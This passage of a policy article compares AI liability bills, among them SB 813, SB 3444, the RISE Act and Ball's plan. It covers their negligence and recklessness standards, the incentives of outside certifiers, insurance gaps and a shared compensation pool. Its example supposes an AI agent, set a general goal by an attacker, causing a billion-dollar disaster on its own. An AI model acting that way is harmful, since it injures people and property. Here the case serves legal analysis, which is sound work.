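| Usual rule, or SB 813 as signed | Negligence | The developer, as far as it can pay |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Intentional misconduct | Victims and their insurers |
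| SB 813, May 2025 version | Negligence, with evidence to rebut the presumption | The developer, as far as it can pay |
| Ball's plan | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Victims and their insurers |
| RISE Act | Negligence, because the attacker is not a professional serving a client | The developer, as far as it can pay |
| SB 3444, if a person directed the attack | Negligence | The developer, as far as it can pay |
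| SB 3444, if the model acted without meaningful human intervention | Intent or recklessness | Victims and their insurers |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Probably negligence | Probably the developer |
| Senate draft | Not settled | Not settled |
| CLAIM Act | Probably no more than negligence | The developer, as far as it can pay |

Under SB 3444, if the attacker had given an AI agent a general goal and left it running for a week, the developer could claim the shield by arguing that its model had committed the crime on its own. The shield would not apply if the attacker had chosen each target and typed each command, so a company would have a stronger defense when people had less control over its product.

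Just as oddly, the developer could owe more for a smaller disaster. If the agent caused $900 million of damage, the developer could owe all of it, because SB 3444 covered only disasters of at least $1 billion. At $2 billion, it would owe nothing unless the victims proved intent or recklessness. Ball suggests that a legislature could instead limit the full safe harbor to incidents below a threshold such as $500 million. Above that, the developer would get only a presumption of reasonable care or no protection at all. The victims in this example would then be in nearly the same position as under the usual rule.

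### Weak points and possible amendments

Under SB 3444, a developer would have written the standard that shielded it from liability, a protocol that had to summarize "potential actions the developer may take" when a model reached a danger threshold. A promise to hold a meeting could have met that requirement. The developer could instead have signed a testing agreement with a federal agency, but the agency only needed access to the models and did not have to find them safe. Still, releasing a model after the agency had warned against it might well have been reckless, and the developer could have lost its protection as a result.

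A group of academics and civil society experts supported SB 813 because independent experts could revise their standards as the technology changed. That supports keeping technical details out of a statute, but it does not require letting each company decide how much risk is acceptable. A legislature could grant the shield only if an outside reviewer finds the framework adequate, and the verifiers in Obernolte and Trahan's draft would assess that adequacy.

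The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that outside certifiers competing for clients would have an incentive to lower their standards. The first version of SB 813 would also have let certifiers audit their own independence. To counter this incentive, Ball proposes that if the commission revoked a lax certifier's license, every company that certifier had approved would lose its liability protection. Developers would then have reason to avoid certifiers with a poor reputation.

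With so few frontier developers, though, a commission might hesitate to revoke a license if that would expose half the industry to lawsuits. Revocation may also come too late, because the shield in the first version of SB 813 depended on whether the model had a certificate "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries". The owners of the burned buildings would therefore have had no claim even if the disaster revealed that the certifier was incompetent.

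A legislature could fix the timing by withdrawing the shield retroactively if the certifier was negligent, or by letting victims sue the certifier. To reduce certifiers' incentive to attract clients by being lenient, it could assign certifiers at random and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. California's final law does neither, and lets a developer choose its verifier and pay it market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This arrangement is less dangerous than it would have been in 2025, because the certificate no longer blocks a lawsuit.

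Most of the shields do not cover recklessness, which generally means ignoring a known serious risk. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that recklessness is not a common standard for highly dangerous activities, where a company's state of mind typically does not matter. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible".

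In the $2 billion case, the developer could argue that a company following its published framework is not reckless. To rebut that, the victims would need internal messages showing that managers knew the safeguards did not work. But a judge might dismiss the case before the victims could demand those messages. An amendment could guarantee victims access to the relevant safety records before any dismissal. It could also end the protection whenever a company knew of a specific danger and failed to act on it or report it, even without proof of recklessness.

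Defenders of a high bar for liability worry that juries will judge companies in hindsight. After a disaster, some employee's ignored warning will nearly always turn up, and a jury may treat it as proof that the company should have known. Ball also fears that judges and juries without expertise would set the first real standards for AI, based on whichever cases happened to reach them. A rule about specific, documented dangers would partly address this concern because it would give juries less room to second-guess every decision.

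Removing the shield would not guarantee that victims get paid. Suppose the developer has $300 million of insurance and can raise another $400 million. Even if the owners win everything, they and their insurers would still bear $1.3 billion of the damage. Legal costs would further reduce what they recover. Ball cites an estimate that only about half the money from tort litigation reaches victims, compared with 85 percent under the vaccine compensation program. The share might be higher in a single large case, but a fund would probably still lose less to overhead.

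Companies facing unlimited liability may also be unable to buy insurance. Ball recalls that in the 1980s makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to find affordable cover, or any at all, because insurers could not predict what courts would award. He treats this as a reason for a safe harbor, but it is at least as good a reason for AI companies to share the cost of a large accident, as nuclear operators do.

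None of the shields in SB 813, SB 3444 or Ball's outline included such an arrangement. An amendment could require each protected developer to insure itself and to pay into a common pool after a disaster. If five other developers each had to contribute $260 million, the pool would cover the missing $1.3 billion. They would surely object to paying for a competitor's mistake, but they would also have a strong reason to make sure the competitor had earned its certificate.
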